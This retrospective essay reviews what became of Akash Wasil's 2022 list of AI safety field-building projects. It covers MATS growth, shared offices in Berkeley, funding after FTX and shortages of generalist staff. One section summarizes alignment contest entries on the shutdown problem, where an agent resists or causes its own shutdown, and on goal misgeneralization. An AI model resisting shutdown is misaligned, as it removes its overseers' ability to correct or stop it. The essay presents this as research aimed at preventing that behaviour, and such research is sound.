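# Akash Wasil's 2022 list of AI safety field-building projects, and what became of them

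## What did the 2022 post propose, and what did readers object?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Its technical part, also called alignment research, studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Field-building increases the number, skill or coordination of the people in a field, for example by running a training program or finding salaries and desks for researchers. In 2022, much of AI safety's money and many of its people came from effective altruism (EA), the movement concerned with doing the most good. People in the field did much of their planning publicly on two web forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum.

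Akash Wasil was one of the field-builders. According to his EA Forum profile, he was at one time a PhD student in clinical psychology at the University of Pennsylvania. By September 2022 he was meeting organizers of university groups and other people who wanted advice on AI safety projects. On 17 September, in *Apply for mentorship in AI Safety field-building*, he offered the same help to anyone who filled in a short form. He wrote that he was doing the job without claiming to be the best person for it.

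Six days earlier, on 11 September 2022, Akash had posted *AI Safety field-building projects I'd like to see*, a list of eleven projects, on both forums.

### The eleven proposals

Wasil described several of the projects as crosses between, or bigger versions of, organizations and programs his readers already knew. MATS, then called SERI MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers who mentor them in research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest AI safety research groups, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning, and the Atlas Fellowship looked for gifted teenagers. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and at the time also ran offices for researchers. The FTX Future Fund, a large funder of AI safety projects in 2022, gave individuals budgets to make grants on its behalf, a practice called regranting.

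| Proposal | Purpose | Model he imagined | Enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global talent search | Find highly talented researchers around the world | A cross between Atlas, the old CFAR and MIRI, with contests, workshops and fellowships | Higher |
| Training program | Train and mentor junior researchers | A big version of MATS with more emphasis on research taste and independent views | Higher |
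| Research infrastructure and coordination | Support researchers in the main EA hubs | A big version of Lightcone running something like Bell Labs; also newsletters, podcasts and debates | Higher |
| Superconnecting | Get money, contacts and mentors to promising people already in EA | Talent scouts who make grants, on the pattern of FTX regranting plus a project incubator | Higher |
| Outreach to experienced researchers | Interest established academics and industry researchers in AI safety and help those who switch | An organization that reads work in related fields and picks out whom to approach | Higher |
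| China | Understand AI in China and whether outreach there is wise; perhaps pilot it | A research group in the style of a think tank | Higher |
| Contests | Turn pieces of the alignment problem into well-advertised contests | An organization that specializes in designing and advertising such contests | Higher |
| Writing for broader audiences | Explain AI safety clearly and persuasively | A book or blog with the rigor of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the sales of a bestseller | Higher |
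| Operations organization | Train people to run projects well | Training in priorities and bottlenecks more than in logistics | Lower |
| EA Academy | Turn promising young EAs into ambitious generalists | A cross between a Lightcone winter retreat and CFAR, with more career planning | Lower |
| Amplification organization | Make the most valuable people more productive | Helpers who find them assistants, therapists and nutritionists | Lower |

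For seven of the eight main projects, Wasil added a line on how the project would lower "P(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Each line is hedged with "maybe". The line for the talent search gives two possibilities, which call for different programs. Maybe a few people as gifted as Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the field's best-known thinkers, had never heard of the problem, and one program could find them. Or maybe the field needed a thousand full-time researchers one to three tiers below that level, and a separate program could find those. Counting new researchers would test the second possibility but barely test the first.

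Wasil thought the projects could reduce risk if an unusually well-qualified person or team carried them out extremely well, but that some of them could do damage. He urged readers to talk to experienced researchers and community-builders before trying a large version of any project, and especially before approaching established scientists. By "organization" he meant one to three people. He thought they could probably test an idea within a few weeks and have something ambitious going within a few months if they had the right skills, experience or mentors. He pointed readers who needed money to the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker that would fund a period of exploration as well as a finished plan.

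Wasil said his proposals were based on the assumption that getting talented people into technical research was one of the best ways to make progress on AI safety. If that was wrong, he thought he was probably undervaluing non-technical work that could buy more time, such as AI governance or outreach to the leaders of AI companies. He planned to think about this in the coming weeks.

### Too few mentors, or too many projects already

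The strongest objection came from a reader on the EA Forum, who had asked a MATS organizer at an EA conference in San Francisco whether a rival program could start at MIT. The organizer answered that only one of the two could survive, because only about 15 people were then capable of this kind of mentoring. This is one person's estimate, reported secondhand, though MATS organizers were well placed to make it. If it was right, the top two items on Akash's list faced a shortage of mentors. A talent search that found a thousand newcomers would have produced about 67 for each mentor.

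Wasil agreed that mentors were a bottleneck but disputed how severe it was. MATS assigned every newcomer to a mentor, but other kinds of program needed fewer mentors. He doubted that any single program could reach everyone able to mentor, and he thought many moderately experienced researchers could already mentor others, much as graduate students supervise undergraduates. New programs could also recruit from different groups, such as philosophers. He also thought, with less confidence, that competition would be healthy. He would not be too surprised if in five years an entirely different program dominated alignment mentorship, or if MATS still dominated but looked extremely different.

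That forecast runs to September 2027, and it is hard to prove wrong. Its two branches cover nearly every outcome except one in which MATS remains the top program and changes little, and "wouldn't be surprised" doesn't commit him to a particular probability. It is better read as a warning against treating the 2022 program as permanent.

On LessWrong another commenter made a broader complaint: reasonably competent people were already trying to do almost everything on the list. For many of the projects, joining one of those efforts would beat starting a new one, and most of the value would come from people at about the 99.5th percentile of the relevant skills. The same commenter allowed for exceptions, such as problems with too few people on them or dull work that nobody wanted, but thought these rare "in the current funding regime". (One gap did come to mind: a nonprofit that would hire independent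 researchers from abroad and get them visas for Berkeley.)

The reader who had raised the mentor shortage pointed out that Vael Gates already worked on outreach to AI researchers, that the organization Concordia already covered AI safety in China, and that AI Safety Support offered a free health coach to people in the field. The reader also said that a personal assistant who worked only for Christiano would save him more time than an amplification organization could.

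Wasil replied that people see one or two projects in an area and assume the area is covered. He thought they overrated the existing organizations, many of which would not live up to their mission statements. If three to seven teams were working on a problem, he expected zero to two to succeed. He agreed about the 99th percentile, but argued that people who belong there often rule themselves out, so more of them should run a test.

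He called the numbers intuitions, and they are imprecise. The forecast allows both two successes out of three teams, which would be a good record, and none out of seven, which would be a disaster. He also did not define success. Still, his reasoning holds over most of that range. If most teams fail, the existence of one team in an area is a poor reason for a capable second team to stay away. The commenter's point about skill also holds, since a second team of ordinary ability adds little. Their underlying disagreement was about how good the existing organizations were, and neither offered evidence on that.

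### Eight weeks later

Both the funding and Wasil's priorities changed before the end of 2022, and his priorities changed first. On 5 November, Wasil, Thomas Larsen and Olivia Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Larsen and Jimenez had both given feedback on the September list, and Jimenez had been considering the talent search with Wasil. The three wrote that a few months earlier they had nearly always encouraged technical people to work on the core of the alignment problem. They now thought that about 40 to 60% of alignment researchers should work on delaying the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and on making AI companies more cautious. They estimated that about 20% already did.

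Their first argument is that a one-year delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year. Emrik, a commenter on the EA Forum copy of the post, expressed this as a formula. Suppose *n* researchers each do *w* units of useful work a year. One of them who spends *t* years on research contributes *wt*. If the same person uses those years to secure a delay of *d* years instead, the whole field gains *nwd*, which is larger whenever *d* > *t*/*n*. With 300 researchers, which another commenter had heard was the size of the field, a year spent buying time breaks even if it produces a delay of about 29 hours.

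Larsen and colleagues added that the years just before AGI arrives will be worth more than earlier ones, because the field will be at its largest, researchers will know which designs they have to make safe, and AI assistants might make a year of work five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. They also believed that the best alignment researchers were perhaps 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher who bought time would be giving it to people who could use it better. They roughly calculated, in an estimate they were still revising, that each hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. They suggested work such as talking with staff at AI companies, building tests that reveal dangerous behavior in a model before its release, and writing papers that tie abstract worries to experiments.

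Linch, another EA Forum commenter, doubted that the multiplier would hold up against opposition from the perhaps 30,000 people trying to make AI more capable. Linch argued that AI companies would happily adopt a cheap safety technique but resist a request to stop, and that the resistance would grow with the number of people who had a stake in continuing. Larsen himself thought the best counterargument was that slowing the more careful companies might let a less careful one reach advanced AI first.

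The most damaging reply came from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, under the follow-up post, *Ways to buy time*. He had asked at least 19 people to make him a case for working on AI alignment, and only two gave one that he did not find clearly flawed. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, seemed to do what its users wanted when it could, and many of the people he asked had no good answer to why a larger version should behave differently. Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could pass his test. He thought outreach by hundreds of others would mostly spread bad arguments, which would lead to useless solutions. He liked parts of the plan, such as safety standards and coordination between companies, but thought people could work on these far better from inside the companies' own safety teams.

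If poor outreach makes AI companies less willing to listen, *d* is negative, and multiplying it by a larger *n* increases the loss. Shah's evidence is thin, since he was the only judge, and he called his estimate for the whole world guesswork. One commenter objected that people could learn to make the case in a few months if they tried, but Shah doubted that most would try. He also said that a few able people could do this work well. But the November post recommended moving a large share of a profession, and I think Shah's objection succeeds against a proposal of that size.

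The new post conflicts with the September list less than the post's title suggests. Larsen and colleagues wanted 20 to 40% of community-builders to work on buying time, up from about 10%, so most would still recruit and support researchers. Wasil moved further from field-building. His profile now puts governance and strategy research ahead of it, and his posts from 2024 include work on verifying international AI agreements.

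Within days of the November post, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the FTX Future Fund ended with it. Wasil had named the AI Safety Field Building Hub as a young group that might already do some of the researcher outreach. By 12 November it had stopped hiring "due to the new funding situation", according to an update to *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub*. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023), where Wasil had sent readers for grants, raised its bar for funding at the end of 2022. It estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In July 2023 it held a little under $1 million, about one month's spending at its recent rate.

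Funding conditions had therefore changed since Wasil wrote the list. The regranting program on which he modeled superconnecting no longer existed. The LessWrong critic's objection had also relied on gaps being rare, as they were under September's funding conditions, but now a gap could open wherever a project ran out of money.

### Judging what came of the list

Four labels describe the state of each proposal in late 2026. "Built" means somebody set up a project that does roughly what Wasil described, and it is still running. "Partly built" means existing projects serve only part of the purpose, or serve it on a much smaller scale. "Built and closed" means such a project started and then ended. "Not found" means a search turned up no such project, though somebody may have tried.

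A project can count as "built" even if its founders never read the post. Many of the ideas were already circulating. The Field Building Hub was announced in July 2022, six weeks before Wasil's list. Later that year, *Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem* proposed, among other things, a London-based copy of MATS, so a new mentorship program could match both lists without being influenced by either.

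A founder who credited the post, or a project in which Wasil took part, would be better evidence of influence. The comments on his list only hint at the first. Someone connected with Ithaka Berlin, a co-living project, offered to help build a superconnecting organization, and two years later another reader was considering the proposals for a directory of projects on AISafety.com. Wasil's own involvement is easier to find. His list had asked for contests, and *Ways to buy time* announced that he and his co-authors were about to launch one, AI Alignment Awards, with up to $100,000 for progress on two alignment problems.

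## Were new researchers found and trained?

Wasil and Jimenez had been considering a global talent search. In November 2022 they instead launched AI Alignment Awards, a pair of contests that was partly a talent search. The organizers said the contests were mainly for people who had never done alignment research, and listed finding promising researchers as the first aim, before raising awareness and making progress on the problems. Open Philanthropy, the EA funder that became Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended a $75,000 grant to support the contests.

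### The contests

One contest was about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system learns a goal its trainers didn't intend and pursues it competently in new situations. For example, a game-playing agent that always finds a coin at the right-hand end of the level during training may just learn to run right. If someone then moves the coin, the agent will still dodge every obstacle, but it will run to the right-hand end instead of to the coin.

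The other contest was about the shutdown problem, which is how to build a powerful AI system that lets people turn it off. An agent usually achieves less of its goal when it is off, so it has a reason to keep people from pressing its shutdown button. But rewarding it for being off gives it a reason to press the button itself.

Anyone could enter by submitting an essay of up to 500 words. Junior researchers would screen the entries if there were many. The senior judges were Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. Langosco had led the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares had led a founding paper on AI systems that accept correction.

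Some readers thought the panel would put off machine learning researchers. One of them, Jan, skimmed the four judges' profiles and found only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among them. Jan wrote that to an outsider it would look as if a community with hundreds of thousands of dollars couldn't find one senior researcher willing to entertain its ideas. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed that large prizes, subjective criteria and an insular panel would look fishy. His contest had a more precise scoring rubric, a more diverse panel and outside reviewers.

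The organizers replied that they had picked people who understood the problems, and that established researchers weren't the main audience. They also thought nobody had yet defined the two problems precisely enough for numerical grading. Jan was unconvinced, and guessed that over 60% of colleagues in the same lab would react badly. The organizers' reply is reasonable for a contest that looks for newcomers. But Wasil had also hoped that researchers outside the field would solve pieces of the alignment problem, and the panel was likely to put them off.

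AI Alignment Awards announced the winners in July 2023. It had received 118 entries and gave seven main prizes totaling $61,000. They ranged from $5,000 to $16,000, far below the advertised maximum of $100,000. The judges often praised an entrant's understanding more than the solution. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a proposal that Wentworth wrote wasn't particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognized, but showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. A $6,000 prize went to a team that used language models to write tests of language models' behavior. One member, Ethan Perez, was an adviser to the contest, so the organizers split the money among the other three.

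The two largest shutdown prizes went to entries with proofs. Maximilian Snyder, who won $11,000, showed that two sensible-sounding requirements conflict. The first is that an agent should prefer the action with the higher expected utility when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown. The second is that it should prefer an action that is better whether or not shutdown happens. An agent that breaks the second requirement is willing to accept a worse outcome in both cases to change its chance of shutdown. Snyder's proof uses a choice among four actions, which can be illustrated with invented numbers.

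| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The agent must prefer A to B, because A is better by one unit either way. It must prefer B to C, because the chance of shutdown is the same and B's expected utility is higher. By the same two rules, it must prefer C to D and D to A, so its preferences are circular. Soares expected the result to be useful for checking proposed solutions, since each must give up one of the requirements.

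Elliott Thornley won the top prize of $16,000. He proved two theorems that together imply, roughly, that the more useful an agent is, the more situations it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown in. He then looked for an assumption of the theorems to drop and settled on completeness. Given two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone who is exactly indifferent between tea and coffee will take the coffee if it comes with a dollar, while someone with what Thornley calls a preferential gap will still have no preference.

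Thornley wanted agents to have a gap in their preferences between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to make shutdown come earlier or later. He would train it by putting it in the same environment many times and rewarding it for balancing its choices. He called the training method speculative and warned that the gaps might not last as the agent became more capable. Soares called the entry "a great start" but wanted it boiled down further.

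This is a good result for $75,000. MATS now arranges $15,680 a month in stipend, housing and computing for each fellow who stays on after the main program, so the same grant would support one of them for less than five months. Wasil had imagined an organization that would get good at running contests by specializing in them. AI Alignment Awards, however, finished its two contests in 2023, so this proposal counts as built and closed.

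### MATS from 31 fellows to 120

The training program has a much longer record. Akash wanted a bigger MATS with more emphasis on research taste, and guessed that MATS might become that one day. MATS has since grown. The table uses MATS's own counts, which come from its *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* pages, the alumni page *Guang-Yuan Hao*, and retrospectives by Rocket, Gil and colleagues for summer 2023 and by MATS for the following winter. The number of applicants for 2026 comes from a May analysis by MATS (2026).

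| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | – |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 | – |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 | 461 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 | 429 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | about 2,200 |

The figures for summer 2026 are planned numbers, though MATS did make about 120 offers. For winter 2023–24, its retrospective gives 20 mentors in one place but names 23 in another, and using 23 would make the ratio 2.7. Many mentors share their fellows with others, and the expected minimum mentoring time is still about an hour a week, so the falling ratio doesn't mean that each fellow now gets nearly four times as much attention.

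MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted about 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24 and between 5 and 6% in summer 2026. It ran its first autumn cohort from 28 September to 4 December 2026, which it described as part of a move to three programs a year.

The evidence on research taste, the ability to pick promising problems and drop bad ones, is weaker. Fellows in winter 2023–24 thought theirs had improved by 1.35 points on a ten-point scale, less than their technical depth (1.53) or their breadth of knowledge (1.93). MATS says applicants to its main technical track now take a test of research taste before they reach a mentor. The program therefore partly selects for the quality that Wasil wanted it to teach, but the proposal still counts as built.

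Wasil also wanted competitors, and several exist. Constellation, which runs an AI safety office in Berkeley, held its Astra Fellowship at the same time as MATS's winter 2023–24 program. A later review of LinkedIn profiles found 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships. MATS had 218, about a third, and GovAI, which works on AI governance, had 118. ERA had 84, Pivotal 67, Talos Network 62, Apart 52, PIBBSS 31, Tarbell 21 and IAPS 12. These counts come from public profiles, so they show only roughly how large each program is.

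### Were there only 15 mentors?

The MATS organizer estimated that about 15 people could do this kind of mentoring. For about a year, the program had close to that many mentors, with 17 in the winter after Wasil's post and 15 the next summer. But MATS was short of money in 2023, so the small number of mentors doesn't prove that nobody else was available. In winter 2023–24, 16 of the 23 named mentors were new to the program.

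Better evidence comes from a year later, when MATS had more offers to mentor than it had places for fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have places for only 80 fellows. Twelve advisers rated the applicants, and MATS generally took those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some rated between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research areas. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 did.

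Some volunteers are probably not good mentors. In a 2024 MATS survey, former fellows got the least from mentors with little time or little mentoring experience. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors also said that taking another fellow would slow their own projects. Even so, the figure of 15 was far too low by 2024, and Wasil was right that the supply of mentors could grow. Some of the new mentors were former fellows, including Marius Hobbhahn, who was a fellow in the winter after Wasil's post.

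In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that AI safety organizations still had too few senior people to supervise juniors, even where they had the money to hire. They therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision, and relied on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. This shortage is consistent with the long list of volunteer mentors, because a fellow needs a few hours of a mentor's time each month for one season, while a junior employee may need supervision for years.

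Interviewees also expected AI agents to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers were getting more out of these tools because they could tell when the code was badly designed.

Teichman's report summarizes impressions from organizations that MATS chose, and MATS benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route to a job. But the report's main finding goes against MATS's interests, because if employers can't absorb the junior researchers who already exist, training more will help less than you would expect from the program's growth.

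### What became of the fellows

The 2024 survey went to people from MATS's first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment work, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing research independently. Independent research can mean a well-funded project or a long job search. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

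People who had left the field had less reason to answer. If none of the alumni who didn't answer did alignment work, the true share was about 36%, and if all of them did, it was about 90%.

The review of 647 LinkedIn profiles put the share still in AI safety at around 80% across the nine fellowships. Its author classified people using AI tools and quick personal judgments, and called the result directional. The review also covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and someone who has moved to another field may well delete the mention. MATS most recently reported that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

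Even a perfect count would not measure the difference the program made. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done otherwise. About 24% said alignment research without a mentor and 13% said with one, so more than a third expected to be doing such research anyway. Another 21% said they would have been at a technology company outside the field. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this figure doesn't separate the weaker answer, "possibly", from "probably".

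MATS quotes Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety company Apollo Research, as saying that the company "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". A founder of Timaeus, an interpretability research group, told the 2024 survey that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give much better evidence. MATS could do this, since its mentors rank their applicants and it keeps a waitlist. It has described the people just below its cutoff as generally quite talented. If many of them also ended up in AI safety, the program's effect on careers would be much smaller than the 75 or 80% figures suggest.

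### The talent search and the thousand researchers

The global talent search has been partly built. The contests did some of this work, and MATS does more. About half of its fellows come from outside the United States, it doesn't require experience in AI safety, and its application includes a 20-minute reasoning test. But Wasil wanted someone to go looking for people who had never heard of the problem, whereas MATS chooses among people who apply. More than a quarter of its summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

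One of Wasil's two reasons for the search was that the field might need a thousand full-time researchers. One estimate put technical AI safety at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022, and the same author's recount in September 2025 came to about 600. Non-technical work grew faster, from about 100 to 500. If the technical field keeps growing at 21% a year, the rate the author fitted to the figures, it will reach a thousand in early 2028.

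The count has errors in both directions. It lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, but leaves out many academics and several Chinese groups. It also lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI with 10 FTEs, while a researcher there put the real number at about 18. MATS's own claims also suggest an undercount. If about 80% of its first 446 fellows work in AI safety or security, that is about 357 people, more than half of the technical estimate, although some work on policy. The field may therefore reach Wasil's thousand before early 2028, or may already have reached it under a broad definition. But a head count can't show how many of the new researchers are as good as he wanted.

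### The EA Academy

The EA Academy, which Wasil modeled partly on Lightcone's Icecone retreat, would have taught young EAs management, community-building, and AI safety. One commenter asked why people going into technical research would need management skills.

According to the late-2025 interviews, employers increasingly wanted people who could manage projects across organizations and turn technical work into policy. In autumn 2026 MATS opened a track for founders, field-builders and what it calls "high-agency generalists", which covers part of the academy's purpose. But the track is for people who want to launch an AI safety project, whereas the academy would have taken younger people still working out what to do. The proposal has therefore been at most partly carried out.

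## Were researchers given workplaces, funding scouts and practical help?

Four of Wasil's proposals were for people already working on AI safety or close to starting: research infrastructure, superconnecting, an operations organization and an amplification organization.

### Two offices in Berkeley

When Wasil posted his list, AI safety researchers already had two shared offices in Berkeley. Lightcone opened one in August 2021. Nate Thomas, who also co-founded the research group Redwood Research, co-founded the other, Constellation.

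Lightcone's Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace wrote in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) that the offices cost about $1.4 million a year, including staff time. Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. They estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests. Three organizations were based there, and MATS fellows worked there during their program.

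Lightcone closed the offices in March 2023, six months after Wasil's list. Habryka had assumed that the EA and AI safety communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and that helping them grow was therefore good. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse added to his doubts. He thought people worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also guessed that safety researchers' work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had made AI easier to sell and so drawn in investment. If he was right, the offices might be doing harm by making this community more productive.

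Habryka also feared that the offices had entrenched a hierarchy, and he regretted giving in to pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people. Many researchers had told him they thought better away from Berkeley. He didn't know whether their work had improved, but their reports weaken the case for Wasil's plan to support researchers in the main EA hubs.

Pace's complaints were about offices in general. One was that organizers have little room to experiment once people depend on a desk. He also saw few new projects begin between people who didn't already have a long history together. Wasil's hope for something like Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory famous for its inventions, depended on such collaborations. Pace would have preferred regular workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers.

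Lightcone then built something close to this at Lighthaven, a former Berkeley hotel that it offered as an event venue in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*. Lightcone mostly charges for the space, and only 10 to 20 people work there permanently, compared with 100 or more who had lasting access to the old offices. One reader of the closure announcement understood that the displaced organizations had, within weeks, raised money from the same funders for a new office. If so, the closure freed Lightcone's staff but did little about the harm Habryka feared.

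### Constellation after 2022

Constellation kept going and grew. Constellation's *Director of Business Operations* (2026), a job advertisement from April, describes a 60,000-square-foot center where 250 people work each day. The organization had about 30 employees and a budget of about $20 million a year, which also pays for fellowships and events. Constellation gives full-time safety researchers funded visits of three to six months, and its Astra Fellowship pairs newcomers with mentors for five months. Constellation reports in *Astra Fellowship* that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Like the MATS figures, this figure has no comparison group.

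Constellation's staff also support fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI and arrange visits for senior decision-makers who want to learn about AI risk. Habryka would probably judge the fellowships and the visits differently. In a 2026 discussion, he suggested asking whether a project sends people to places whose incentives favor building more powerful AI, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. The fellowships look closer to the first kind and the visits to the second.

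That discussion followed Asya Bergal's article *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, accepted that field-building can do harm but thought its record was good overall. She argued that anyone who blames it for speeding up the AI companies should also credit it with the movement that warns about them. She expected any further acceleration to be small because AI now attracts so much other money and talent. Habryka agreed that both the harms and the benefits count, but still found it plausible that the net effect was negative. Their disagreement depends on what would have happened without the movement, which neither could show.

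Bergal also reported that Constellation was looking for a new chief executive to set its strategy. Eight months later, in November 2026, Constellation still had an interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, who had previously run its events and coordination work.

Shared offices also spread beyond Berkeley. LISA, a shared office in London, is among the largest recipients of grants from Bergal's team. The team also pays for events by FAR.AI and has supported the Curve, a conference for people who disagree about AI. A commenter had asked why Wasil's list didn't include a conference.

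There is little evidence on how much the offices helped. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Only 15 named Lightcone, and 12 of those answers were about its website, LessWrong. University groups got 82 mentions. But an office mostly serves people who have already chosen their careers, so a survey about career choice would miss much of its value.

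The infrastructure proposal counts as built, although Constellation is more like a host for many separate groups than like Bell Labs. Wasil's own contribution was smaller. He had been considering a podcast or newsletter and posted podcast interviews in late 2022, around the time he shifted his focus to buying time. He later worked for several AI policy organizations.

### Scouts with money

Superconnecting would have combined scouting, grants and help with starting projects. Wasil's model for the grants was regranting, in which a person with a budget looks for promising people and recommends grants to them. The funder checks each recommendation for legal problems and obvious risks, then pays. A regrantor may know the applicant or the subject far better than the funder's staff, and can approach someone who would never have applied. But regrantors tend to fund people they already know. Habryka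 had written in October 2022 that he worried about being shut out of important inner circles, even though he was well connected. Giving scouts budgets could make this exclusion worse for people with fewer connections.

After the FTX scheme ended, the online funding platform Manifund started a regranting program in 2023. But most of the money doesn't go through regranting. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, which now has 11 staff, gave away over $150 million in 2025, or nearly $14 million per person. Its largest grantees are established organizations such as MATS, Constellation and the career advisers 80,000 Hours. It also funds individuals, but a team with that much to give away probably can't spend long looking for unknown people who need $20,000. Scouts would be most useful for grants of that size.

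The best argument for superconnecting is the experience of some people who entered the field without it. Bergal asked several people in the field how they got there. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, began safety research in 2022 on a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He said the grant left him no excuse not to try, since he no longer had to worry about money, and that it encouraged him that somebody was willing to bet on him. His MATS mentor and others in the Bay Area then urged him to start Apollo. Max Nadeau, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, went to a small retreat in 2022 and called his being there "extremely random". He expected to spend three days in the area, but someone at the retreat offered him a job teaching at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp. He stayed six weeks, and the job led to an internship.

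Bergal chose these cases to illustrate her argument, so they can't show how often a grant or an introduction changes a career. They do suggest that the present system depends on luck, and that scouts could reduce this dependence.

Several programs now help people start projects, the last part of Wasil's idea. Constellation's incubator takes three to six founding teams at a time and gives them desks, an adviser from its staff and introductions to funders. Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab also run programs for founders. On a much smaller scale, *What new x- or s-risk fieldbuilding organisations would you like to see* includes an offer to introduce would-be founders to people in the field and review their grant applications.

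MATS's founding and field-building track ran for the first time in autumn 2026. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* says the track is needed because AI safety has more good ideas than people to run them, and money is arriving faster than organizations can use it. Fellows had 10 weeks to launch something, with weekly guidance from founders and directors, and could apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS has since lengthened the program to 12 weeks. In one stream, the investor and grantmaker Halcyon asks fellows to go through thousands of people in its database and match them with organizations it supports, which is very close to what Wasil meant by superconnecting.

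It is too early to judge the track because its first round has only just ended. MATS had already counted more than 30 initiatives by its alumni before the track began, so the track will make a difference only if it produces more or better organizations than MATS fellows were already founding.

Superconnecting exists in part. Programs offer grants, introductions and incubation, but mostly separately, and most of these programs still rely on people to apply.

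### The shortage of people to run things

Wasil put the operations organization among his less exciting ideas. Since then, more people in the field have come to think the worst shortage is in operations.

Chris Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, counted over 20 full-time fellowships and knew of only three for non-researchers, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. Clay argued that this wastes talent, because someone at the 94th percentile in research might miss every research fellowship but be at the 99th percentile in government work or advocacy. Many people in those jobs, Clay added, came in as researchers and are using their second-best skill. Clay also suspected that employers would prefer a manager who had been through MATS to an experienced manager from a technology company, because they would see MATS as proof of commitment.

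A commenter who had done a lot of hiring would indeed pick the former researcher, but for another reason. The commenter argued that a researcher can learn to manage, but a manager without technical understanding can't set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical people at an EA organization until every one of them dropped out. The argument is good for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but much weaker for jobs in events, recruitment or finance.

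In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates made a stronger claim in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, drawing on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They wrote that organizations they knew often got dozens of qualified applicants for a research job. For other jobs, these organizations often got hundreds of applications, of which zero to five came from people with the necessary commitment, competence and knowledge of AI safety.

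Topaz and colleagues also estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programs for other work would train about 300. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because they say the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, so training is split in roughly the same proportion as jobs. The hiring results matter more because they show employers failing to fill posts, though Topaz and colleagues don't name those employers. They also had a program to promote, since the post announced the Generator Residency, a new scheme for generalists run by Constellation and the field-building group Kairos.

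Their critics disagree about how long it takes to learn enough about AI safety. Topaz and colleagues would hire accountants, lawyers and HR staff from outside the field, but thought program managers needed a deep understanding of it. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) thought that a good senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks, but that professional judgment takes years to develop. The organizer of a career bootcamp had met many accomplished generalists who wanted to move into fields like AI safety, and was surprised to hear of a shortage.

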